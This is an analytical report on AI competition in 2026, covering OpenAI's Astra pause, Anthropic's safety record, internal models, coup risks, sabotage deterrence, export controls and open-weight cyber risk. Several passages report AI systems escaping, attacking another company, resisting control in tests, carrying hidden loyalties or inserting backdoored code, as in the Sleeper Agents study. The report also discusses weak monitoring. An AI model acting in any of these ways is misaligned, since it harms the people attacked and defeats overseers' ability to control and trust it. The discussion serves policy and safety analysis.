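OpenAI also slowed down while it had a strong rival. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra, an unreleased model. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

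On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, which follows pre-training, a model tries out actions and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it checked its safeguards in smaller runs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical, the rating that triggers the strictest requirements in the company's framework. OpenAI had therefore slowed down before the formal rating, on preliminary evidence.

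OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". They also came at a bad time for its business. Liu (2026) reported in *急踩刹车*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion, and some OpenAI shareholders were disappointed that OpenAI was not catching up. In one version of *Racing to the Precipice*, the weaker competitors take the larger risks, but OpenAI accepted a delay even though it was behind commercially.

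The pause is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would have done without an accident. Its models had just attacked another company, and a second attack could have driven away customers or led to new regulation. Competition may also have kept the pause short. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said new models would still arrive soon and that the delay would affect later releases. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning and two days after the Critical rating.

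OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that the company had significantly strengthened Astra's protections against harmful cyber actions before the release. The dates alone don't show whether four weeks were enough for that work or whether a longer delay would have hurt OpenAI too much with Anthropic ahead.

Liu describes online comments that doubted safety was the real reason for the pause. They suggested that it was marketing, or that developers might start to cite safety when a training run had gone badly. The comments offered no evidence, and OpenAI described its technical changes in some detail, but outsiders could not check whether the work met the company's own standard. In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months, so the August measures had not ended the problem.

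### Restricted releases and the market for safety

Developers have also held back parts of their products. OpenAI gave only a small group of trusted testers access to Astra's strongest cyber functions. It admitted that this would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The rest of Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users within days, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

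Developers lose some sales when they impose restrictions like these, so competition does not always override caution. They lose fewer sales when rivals impose restrictions too. Anthropic had already limited Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, so customers who wanted unrestricted cyber tools had fewer alternatives.

Chinese developers have also become more careful recently, although they are trying to catch up with American ones. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that developers published a safety report for only 3.6%. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes tests by independent evaluators. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control.

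Moonshot gave up some performance for safety. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The previous model scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement.

Thorbecke suggests that self-interest may do more for safety than a formal agreement between countries, because companies can't please investors with products that are too dangerous to release. On this view, competition and safety can support each other, at least where customers notice the danger.

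Pressure from customers can also make companies less safe. Zarkesh's second example of a safety policy dropped because of competition involves "zero data retention", which means that an AI company does not store what a business customer sends to its models. Anthropic decided to end this arrangement and then reversed the decision. Stored data can help a company detect misuse, but customers have good reasons to want their information deleted. If Zarkesh is right that competition caused the reversal, Anthropic kept a feature its customers valued even though this made everyone else somewhat less safe.

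A careful company may also raise standards by setting an example. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its framework that December, and other developers later did the same. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds that many include a commitment to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the right safeguards are in place.

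Other companies may have copied Anthropic, but governments were also asking for safety policies, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic's example contributed. Britain requested policies from leading companies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. If rivals did copy Anthropic's commitment to halt, they might also follow when it withdraws that commitment.

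### Whether a careful developer has to stay ahead

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have long presented their company as the more cautious of the two. They argue that others will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic takes part, so it is better to have a frontier developer that takes the dangers seriously. Such a company can study the most capable models, show that safeguards are practical and influence regulation, but it loses much of that influence if it falls behind. In 2026 Anthropic said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Fortune, 2026).

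Zarkesh accepts that these motives are sincere but thinks they have had bad effects. If people believe the world is safer with Anthropic in front, almost any compromise that keeps it there can seem altruistic. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable.

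He also thinks the belief distorts how Anthropic sees its rivals. The more responsible OpenAI appears, the harder it is to use safety to justify competing with it, so Anthropic's staff have a reason to think badly of it. Zarkesh says this has hampered cooperation. He praises OpenAI for publishing measurements of its models' training progress in November 2026 without assurance that others would do the same. But he acknowledges that OpenAI may favour a limit based on those measurements because it would help OpenAI compete.

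Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% if no careful developer took part in the race. If a careful one joins, the added competition makes everyone hurry, and the chance becomes 25% if another developer wins and 10% if the careful one does. Joining then lowers the overall risk only if the careful developer has more than a one-in-three chance of winning.

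If competition weakens Anthropic's safeguards until its own risk is 15%, it needs a better than even chance of winning for taking part to help. But if its research and example offset the extra hurry, so that the risk from the others stays at 20%, taking part helps however small its chance of winning. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has considerably accelerated the race by advancing the frontier and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. Its defenders put more weight on its research and example. Nobody has measured these effects, and Anthropic's view of how careless its rivals are may be affected by the bias that Zarkesh describes.

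Other critics object to Anthropic's conduct without taking a position on whether it should exist. On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the removal of the commitment to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Next Web noted that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so their signatures do not show that they agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

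In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because one could do it more safely than others. He argues that anyone who tries has an even greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, Anthropic would have to be safer than OpenAI and also do all it could to end the race, even when a proposed limit would hurt its own position.

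Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires. He credits Anthropic with taking bold stands at substantial sacrifice and building a relatively strong safety culture, but he considers that culture inadequate. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, similarly admitted when he defended Coxon in September that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making AI act as intended once it is far more capable than humans.

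### What outsiders can find out

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend (misalignment). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models had limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

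METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic publishes more than most developers, but a reader who relied on its published report would therefore have had too favourable a view of its precautions. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, it will probably rise as models improve unless the safeguards improve too.

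Weak monitoring might result from haste, but it might also result from technical difficulty, since nobody yet knows how to monitor thousands of AI agents reliably. Pachocki wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. If the methods do not exist, a developer without rivals would lack them too, but it could wait for researchers to develop them, which a developer in a race may feel unable to do.

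Outsiders see even less when companies keep their models internal. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had trouble controlling them in tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

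Withholding such models would be a costly act of caution. But the companies could still use the models for research, including research on their successors, so the companies might keep racing out of public view. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Chan thought the tests that developers publish before a release might not represent how the companies actually use their models.

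The public record is also selective. Companies have more reason to announce a pause than to disclose that they skipped a test, while journalists and departing employees are more likely to draw attention to failures. So comparing the number of known pauses with the number of known shortcuts would not show how competition usually affects a developer.

Internal documents would be much better evidence of competitive pressure than release dates. Suppose a company planned eight weeks of tests, learned that a rival would release a model in three, and then cut the tests to two. The documents could show the original plan and the managers' stated reasons for changing it. Outside evaluators could look for such cases if they had access to those documents. Since October 2026, six METR staff have had access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow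 redactions.

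## How control by one company or government feeds a race for supremacy

Concentrated control might feed an AI race because some developers and officials expect whoever first builds a powerful enough AI system to gain a lead that nobody can ever close. Anyone who expects this has far more reason to hurry than a company that only wants to sell more subscriptions. Such a company can win back customers it loses to a rival by making a better product.

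According to this argument, people believe that a lead in AI will bring lasting dominance, and their rivals fear being shut out. Each side then becomes more secretive and accepts more risk to gain that lead.

### From a belief about dominance to greater risks

Many influential people say they believe that leading in AI could bring supremacy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, would give a "decisive economic and military advantage". The same year, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted a coalition of democracies to use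 AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

Such statements can also serve other purposes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that OpenAI has cited the race with China when arguing against restrictions on using copyrighted material, restrictions it had commercial reasons to oppose anyway.

It is much less clear that a lead would bring dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as numbered levels. A state with level 30 might overwhelm one with level 15, but not necessarily one with level 29. A winner would therefore need a large lead, and rivals have several ways to reduce it. They can train their own models on the leader's outputs (distillation) or steal the leader's model weights. On a five-level security scale, only the top level keeps out the best-equipped state hackers, and the paper puts AI companies at level two or three. A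 desperate rival could also sabotage the leader's data centres. But AI that speeds up AI research might turn a small lead into a large one, and the paper leaves open whether this would outweigh rivals' efforts to close the gap.

A race can start even if the belief is false. Each side only has to think that it might be true, or that its rival thinks so.

The fear of exclusion has been easier to understand since the US order against Fable and Mythos in June 2026, which made no exception for citizens of allied countries. It is harder to show what governments do when they fear falling behind. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly resorted to military conflict. The players were not risking a real country, so the result is weak evidence of how a government would behave.

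There is even less evidence of growing secrecy. A state in a race has reason to hide its research so that rivals cannot copy it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the state loses either way, because rivals will keep pace if their spying succeeds and may attack if it fails. But Rendall and colleagues do not yet see secrecy and technology controls in AI like those of the nuclear arms race. The Trump administration has not published its framework for frontier models, so, as Conner notes, it is unclear which models the framework covers. But keeping government rules secret is little evidence that researchers are hiding their work.

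Katzke and Futerman use a numerical example to show how a state could come to accept more risk. Suppose the US government thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it, and that losing control would threaten human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one and either become dominant or lose control of it. If the US government considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, it will go ahead.

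Fairly small changes to the example reverse the decision. If an agreement with reliable checks cut the 20% to 5%, the government would do better to hold back. It would also hold back if it expected China to keep control of its system and thought human extinction more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance.

Fear of China affected American policy in the spring of 2026. In May, President Trump withdrew an executive order on government review of frontier models before release, hours before he was due to sign it. Just Security reports that he worried it could slow American firms competing with China. The order he signed on 2 June kept the review voluntary and gave the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. This is fairly direct evidence that competition with a foreign rival can weaken a state's precautions, although American companies also had commercial reasons to want a shorter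 review.

### What a winner could do at home

If one developer or government won the race, outsiders would find it harder to catch its mistakes. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable, Anthropic replied that a competitor's model could do the same things. Nobody could have made that comparison if only one company had a frontier model. The only tests would be the monopolist's own, and regulators would have no other team with similar experience to consult.

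The winner might also use its lead to take power. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. AI systems that could do their work would remove this obstacle. According to the report, heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and it could happen even in an established democracy.

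One route to a coup is for a leader to replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone. A developer could also train a hidden loyalty into a model that many institutions, including the army, later use. Or a few people could keep the strongest models to themselves, so that nobody else has comparable help in planning or resisting a coup. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to take part in coups, and outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties.

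Nobody has yet staged such a coup, but researchers have shown that a model can hide its behaviour in simpler ways. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Creating a loyalty that guides a model through a long and unfamiliar plan would be much harder than training it to respond to a date.

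Anyone who took power this way would also have to trust the AI, because they would have dismissed the people who might have kept it in check. If the AI's goals differed from its owner's, the coup could end with the AI in control.

Katzke and Futerman raise the same danger in reply to those who want the United States to race in defence of democracy. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, it would also let the few people who controlled it dominate their own country. A government in a race would have to build it quickly and secretly, which would leave courts, legislators and voters little chance to set limits beforehand.

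### The case for staying ahead

Aschenbrenner thought that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make its AI safe and still come first, but a country one week ahead could not. *Racing to the Precipice* supports him on this point. He also thought that the United States could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

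It also matters who wins. A totalitarian government with superintelligence might watch and manipulate its people so effectively that they could never remove it. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, call this a reasonable fear. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would make tyranny permanent can accept considerable risk to prevent it without being inconsistent, especially if they think the risk of losing control of AI is small.

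If only one side holds back, the other may gain supremacy. If the United States paused, it might not know whether China had a secret project, and an agreement would help only if each side could check on the other. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Monitoring would then be much harder, and a pause would favour whoever was willing to cheat.

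Safety research may also depend on the development of stronger models. Researchers often cannot tell whether a method that works on a weak model will work on a stronger one, and stronger models can do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI development would slow safety research too. Slower development would also delay the medical and economic benefits of better AI, which matters to people who are ill or poor now.

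The argument about a reserve is strongest when the lead is long and the leader intends to use it for safety. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. That comparison leaves out unreleased models, but if it is roughly right, American developers could not pause for long without losing their lead. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States intends to use its lead for safety, because the Trump administration has declared that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people want.

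They add that Aschenbrenner does not explain how the United States would get China to accept its safety regime without a war. His argument about tyranny also depends on the American winner remaining democratic, and the possibility of a coup makes that less certain.

### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would bring military dominance, and ask what a race to build it would be like. A nuclear-armed rival would have to treat an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Even an attack with conventional weapons or computer viruses could start a wider war.

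If the assumption is true, the developer is also more likely to lose control. Only a very sudden advance could bring dominance, because gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. But a sudden advance would also leave researchers the least time to check whether their methods of control still worked. Someone who gives up the assumption to avoid these dangers has much less reason to race.

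Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over it. Yet the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and might do so again if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself. AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so each side could enter a war believing it would win. The United States might also run these risks and still lose the race.

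Safety tests would also be less useful in a race. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, learning that a model is dangerous helps little if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If racing doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaced it. This partly answers the argument that safety research needs frontier models, since a race would produce those models sooner but leave less time to learn from them.

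Even if AI did what its owner wanted, the owner could misuse it or a frightened rival could attack. Countries deal with such problems through laws and treaties, which take time to negotiate no matter how fast AI research moves.

All of this depends on whether one country's restraint affects the other's choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think none is certain to, and that each side can influence the other. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by treating the race as a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as the coordination game in RAND's analysis. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that countries could move towards a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest.

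Talking about a race can help to start one if each side responds to what it expects of the other. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh made this point in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warning that the rhetoric is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it can make other countries feel threatened and discourage the patient discussion that safe development needs. An actual race would add the danger of cut corners and conflict, and a victory would concentrate power in the winner's hands. They wanted governments and researchers to describe AI as a shared project instead.

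A change of language would probably not be enough if governments already had good evidence of a rival's secret project. It would matter more if they were still uncertain, and for now China's intentions are very uncertain.

### Whether China is racing

In a 2026 chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh later argued that the narrative of a race to superintelligence between the United States and China is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of them probably believe it, while others may exaggerate the threat. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they benefit when a government worries more about China than about regulating them.

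The American government has not consistently behaved as if it were in such a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If it thought the first superintelligence would determine who ruled the world, it would be unlikely to let its main rival buy the hardware to build one.

China's published plans put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for the use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A country could reach those targets with good, cheap models that were some way behind the best.

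But Chinese companies have greater ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. A country can pursue wide adoption and still race for supremacy, since the same models and data centres can serve both aims. And public statements reveal little about military projects, which any government would try to hide.

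The evidence therefore fits a commercial race among American and Chinese companies better than a race between their governments for permanent dominance. This gives the United States some reason not to start a crash programme, which could push China into the race that the programme was meant to win. It offers less reassurance about safety, because companies can cut corners to get ahead of each other without any government telling them to.

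### Deterrence through sabotage

Another proposal relies on threats to stop any country from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attacks in the Cold War. If one state seemed close to dominance, its rivals could disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres, so no state would expect to gain by seeking dominance.

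They present MAIM as a situation that "may soon exist between major powers" and say they are not calling for attacks. They also oppose a race, because they fear that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. To make the threats less likely to end in war, they suggest that states agree in advance on which actions would provoke which responses, and build data centres far from cities.

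MAIM would not require rivals to trust each other or sign a treaty, and it relies on a weakness that already exists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no country can currently protect data centres from sabotage or missiles by a well-equipped state, and that either would probably stop work at the affected site almost at once.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker on the question of when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas outsiders may not know that a training run has produced something dangerous. A state could therefore attack a harmless project or wait too long to attack a dangerous one. Destroying a data centre might also only delay a project that had other computers and copies of its weights elsewhere.

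A rival may not believe the threat either. Wildeford and Delaney argue against MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). Rendall and colleagues, who cite them, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power to stop something that looks harmless. They also think it unclear whether cyberattacks alone would be enough. The threat would be more believable once a project was obviously close to success, but by then it might be too late to stop the project.

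Even an uncertain threat may make a dash for dominance less attractive, as supporters of MAIM could argue, but it would also keep each side watching for signs that the other was about to strike. Root's model for RAND, which ends in mutual sabotage, somewhat supports this worry.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

In 2026 governments also began to intervene directly in who could use AI and on what terms. The United States acted twice against Anthropic, and China proposed controls on its own exports. None of these measures limited the training of stronger models.

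The Commerce Department's order of 12 June followed a warning from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people could get around Fable's safeguards. The administration had asked Amazon for feedback, according to a person familiar with the discussions. Senior officials spent the next 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an official complained that Anthropic's response had damaged the government's trust.

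Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The order gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders had little basis for judging who was right.

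The department lifted the controls after less than three weeks. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them. Bove (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had used the time to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere.

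The order also affected Anthropic's main competitor. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June, and it received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic. So the intervention slowed releases, but only by weeks. It may also have slowed some research, because Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the models too.

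Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models. Foreign customers had just learned that an American model could become unavailable overnight, which gave them a reason to prefer one they could run themselves. The order probably increased the fear of exclusion more than it slowed the race, though there is little public evidence of how many customers switched because of it, or that any government sped up its own AI project in response.

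It also increased the president's power over AI companies. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that secret rules could let a government give its own party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the opposition. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the supposedly voluntary testing programme an involuntary system of preapproval, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described it as "arbitrary" and "post-hoc".

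Even Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, as long as it follows a transparent process set out in law. Both sides therefore accepted that a developer should not always make the final decision on a release, but they disagreed about whether a few officials should make it instead.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began earlier in the year. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that limits its role in military contracts.

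Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

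The designation seems to have redirected military work without slowing it. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract to supply classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. The timing doesn't show whether OpenAI accepted weaker conditions, but a developer that sees a competitor lose business for setting conditions has a reason to ask for fewer. Chilean inspection stations similarly became more lenient when drivers could go elsewhere.

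The dispute also matters to the risk of a coup, because mass surveillance and weapons that need no soldiers would help a small group seize power. A supplier that refuses to provide them is one obstacle, but a weaker one if the government can punish the refusal. Yet nobody elected Anthropic to decide what the armed forces may do, and a company able to alter a military system could also abuse that ability. The appeals court's concern about unchecked power in the supplier's hands and Anthropic's concern about unchecked power in the government's hands are both reasonable.

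### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

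The draft already affects exporters, who must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, ChinaTalk reported in October. It is too early to tell how many exports it will delay. Like the American order, the draft treats advanced AI as something a state may withhold from foreigners, which could strengthen the fear of exclusion on both sides. The draft would not stop Chinese developers from building stronger models for use at home.

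It would also do little to keep existing Chinese models from foreign competitors. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for new open-source exports. Developers abroad could keep using and modifying the Chinese models they have already downloaded, whatever China put on the final list.

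## Why the release of model weights cannot be reversed, and who gains from it

After a developer publishes a model's weights, people copy them to computers around the world, and no company or government can get every copy back. China's draft export controls exempt models that are already public, but extending them to those models would have made little difference.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that once a model's weights are released, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban a customer, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the model's built-in refusals, usually with little expertise or expense.

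Honest users also benefit from the developer's loss of control over the model. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines, so its data never reaches the developer. It can also rely on the model staying available and unchanged, which Anthropic's customers could not do with Fable in June 2026. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's.

Some published models need far more memory than a home computer has. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Most people would have to rent servers to run it, and the company renting them out could turn away suspicious customers. But this obstacle may not last long. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within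 a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

### How one release binds everyone

Suppose five developers have equally capable models. Four sell access with careful monitoring, and the fifth publishes its weights. An attacker can then use the fifth model and ignore the others. The four careful developers still pay for their safeguards, but those safeguards now protect the public much less. *Beyond the Binary* observes that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. The most optimistic developer therefore decides for all of them, as in the unilateralist's curse.

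Governments are in a similar position. A country can forbid its companies to publish a model, or even to use one, but attackers elsewhere keep their copies.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, but if it waits, it can still publish later. Suppose publication would bring 1 unit of benefit a month, with a 10% chance that the model does 100 units of permanent harm. Waiting three months for better tests gives up 3 units of benefit. If the tests are reliable, waiting avoids an expected harm of 10 units, so it is worthwhile. But if a rival will publish a similar model in the meantime, the developer gives up the 3 units and prevents very little harm.

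### Marginal risk

An attacker who uses an open-weight model might have managed without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* for assessing marginal risk, the extra harm a released model makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Their framework begins by identifying a specific threat, the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The next steps are to look for evidence of added risk, assess how easily people could defend against it, and state what remains uncertain. When they applied this framework to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most offered too little evidence to establish how large the marginal risk was.

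The web browser Firefox's code is public, so outsiders can see a security fix before most users have installed it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Skilled attackers have long been able to work out a flaw by studying its fix, so the model did not create this threat. Closed models with similar abilities were available months earlier, though their developers could notice what a customer was doing or refuse to help. The marginal risk therefore comes from attackers who lack the skill or time to do this themselves and could not get enough help from a closed model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could reduce this risk by delivering updates sooner after it publishes a fix.

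Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups want to attack in this way. Thirty can do it without a model, and another 40 could get a closed model to help despite its safeguards. The open model then makes attacks possible for the remaining 30. If better safeguards cut the 40 to 10, the open model would make attacks possible for 60. The marginal risk of publishing a model rises as the safeguards on closed models improve, even if the open model stays the same.

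Price also affects how many attacks a group can afford. AISI found that, on cyber tasks both models could solve every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost $0.28. So an attacker who already had access to a closed model might still gain a lot from an open one.

The choice of baseline can also hide a gradual increase in danger. If each new open-weight model is 5% more dangerous than the last, every developer can reasonably call its own contribution small, but after ten such releases the danger has grown by 63%. Marginal risk is useful for judging a single release, but a government also has to decide how much total risk it will tolerate.

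### How far open models trail closed ones

The delay between a closed model and an open-weight model of similar ability, most recently estimated at about three months, gives defenders time to prepare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a combined index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

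The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. According to Raschka's figures, the gap has not narrowed steadily since 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
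| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4–7 months |

AISI had estimated the gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December 2026, it found that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

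The estimated gap between open and closed models depends partly on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on benchmarks whose questions are secret. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or similar ones, which would make the models look better than they are. All these estimates also compare published models with closed models that customers can use. The leading companies may have reached the same level earlier with models they didn't release.

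### What defenders can do with the delay

Software companies can use closed models to find their own flaws before attackers have equally good tools. In early 2026 Anthropic worked with Mozilla to search Firefox for flaws. In two weeks Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws, 14 of which Mozilla rated highly severe, and Mozilla sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. In June Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the first open-weight model to match Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrower cyber tasks.

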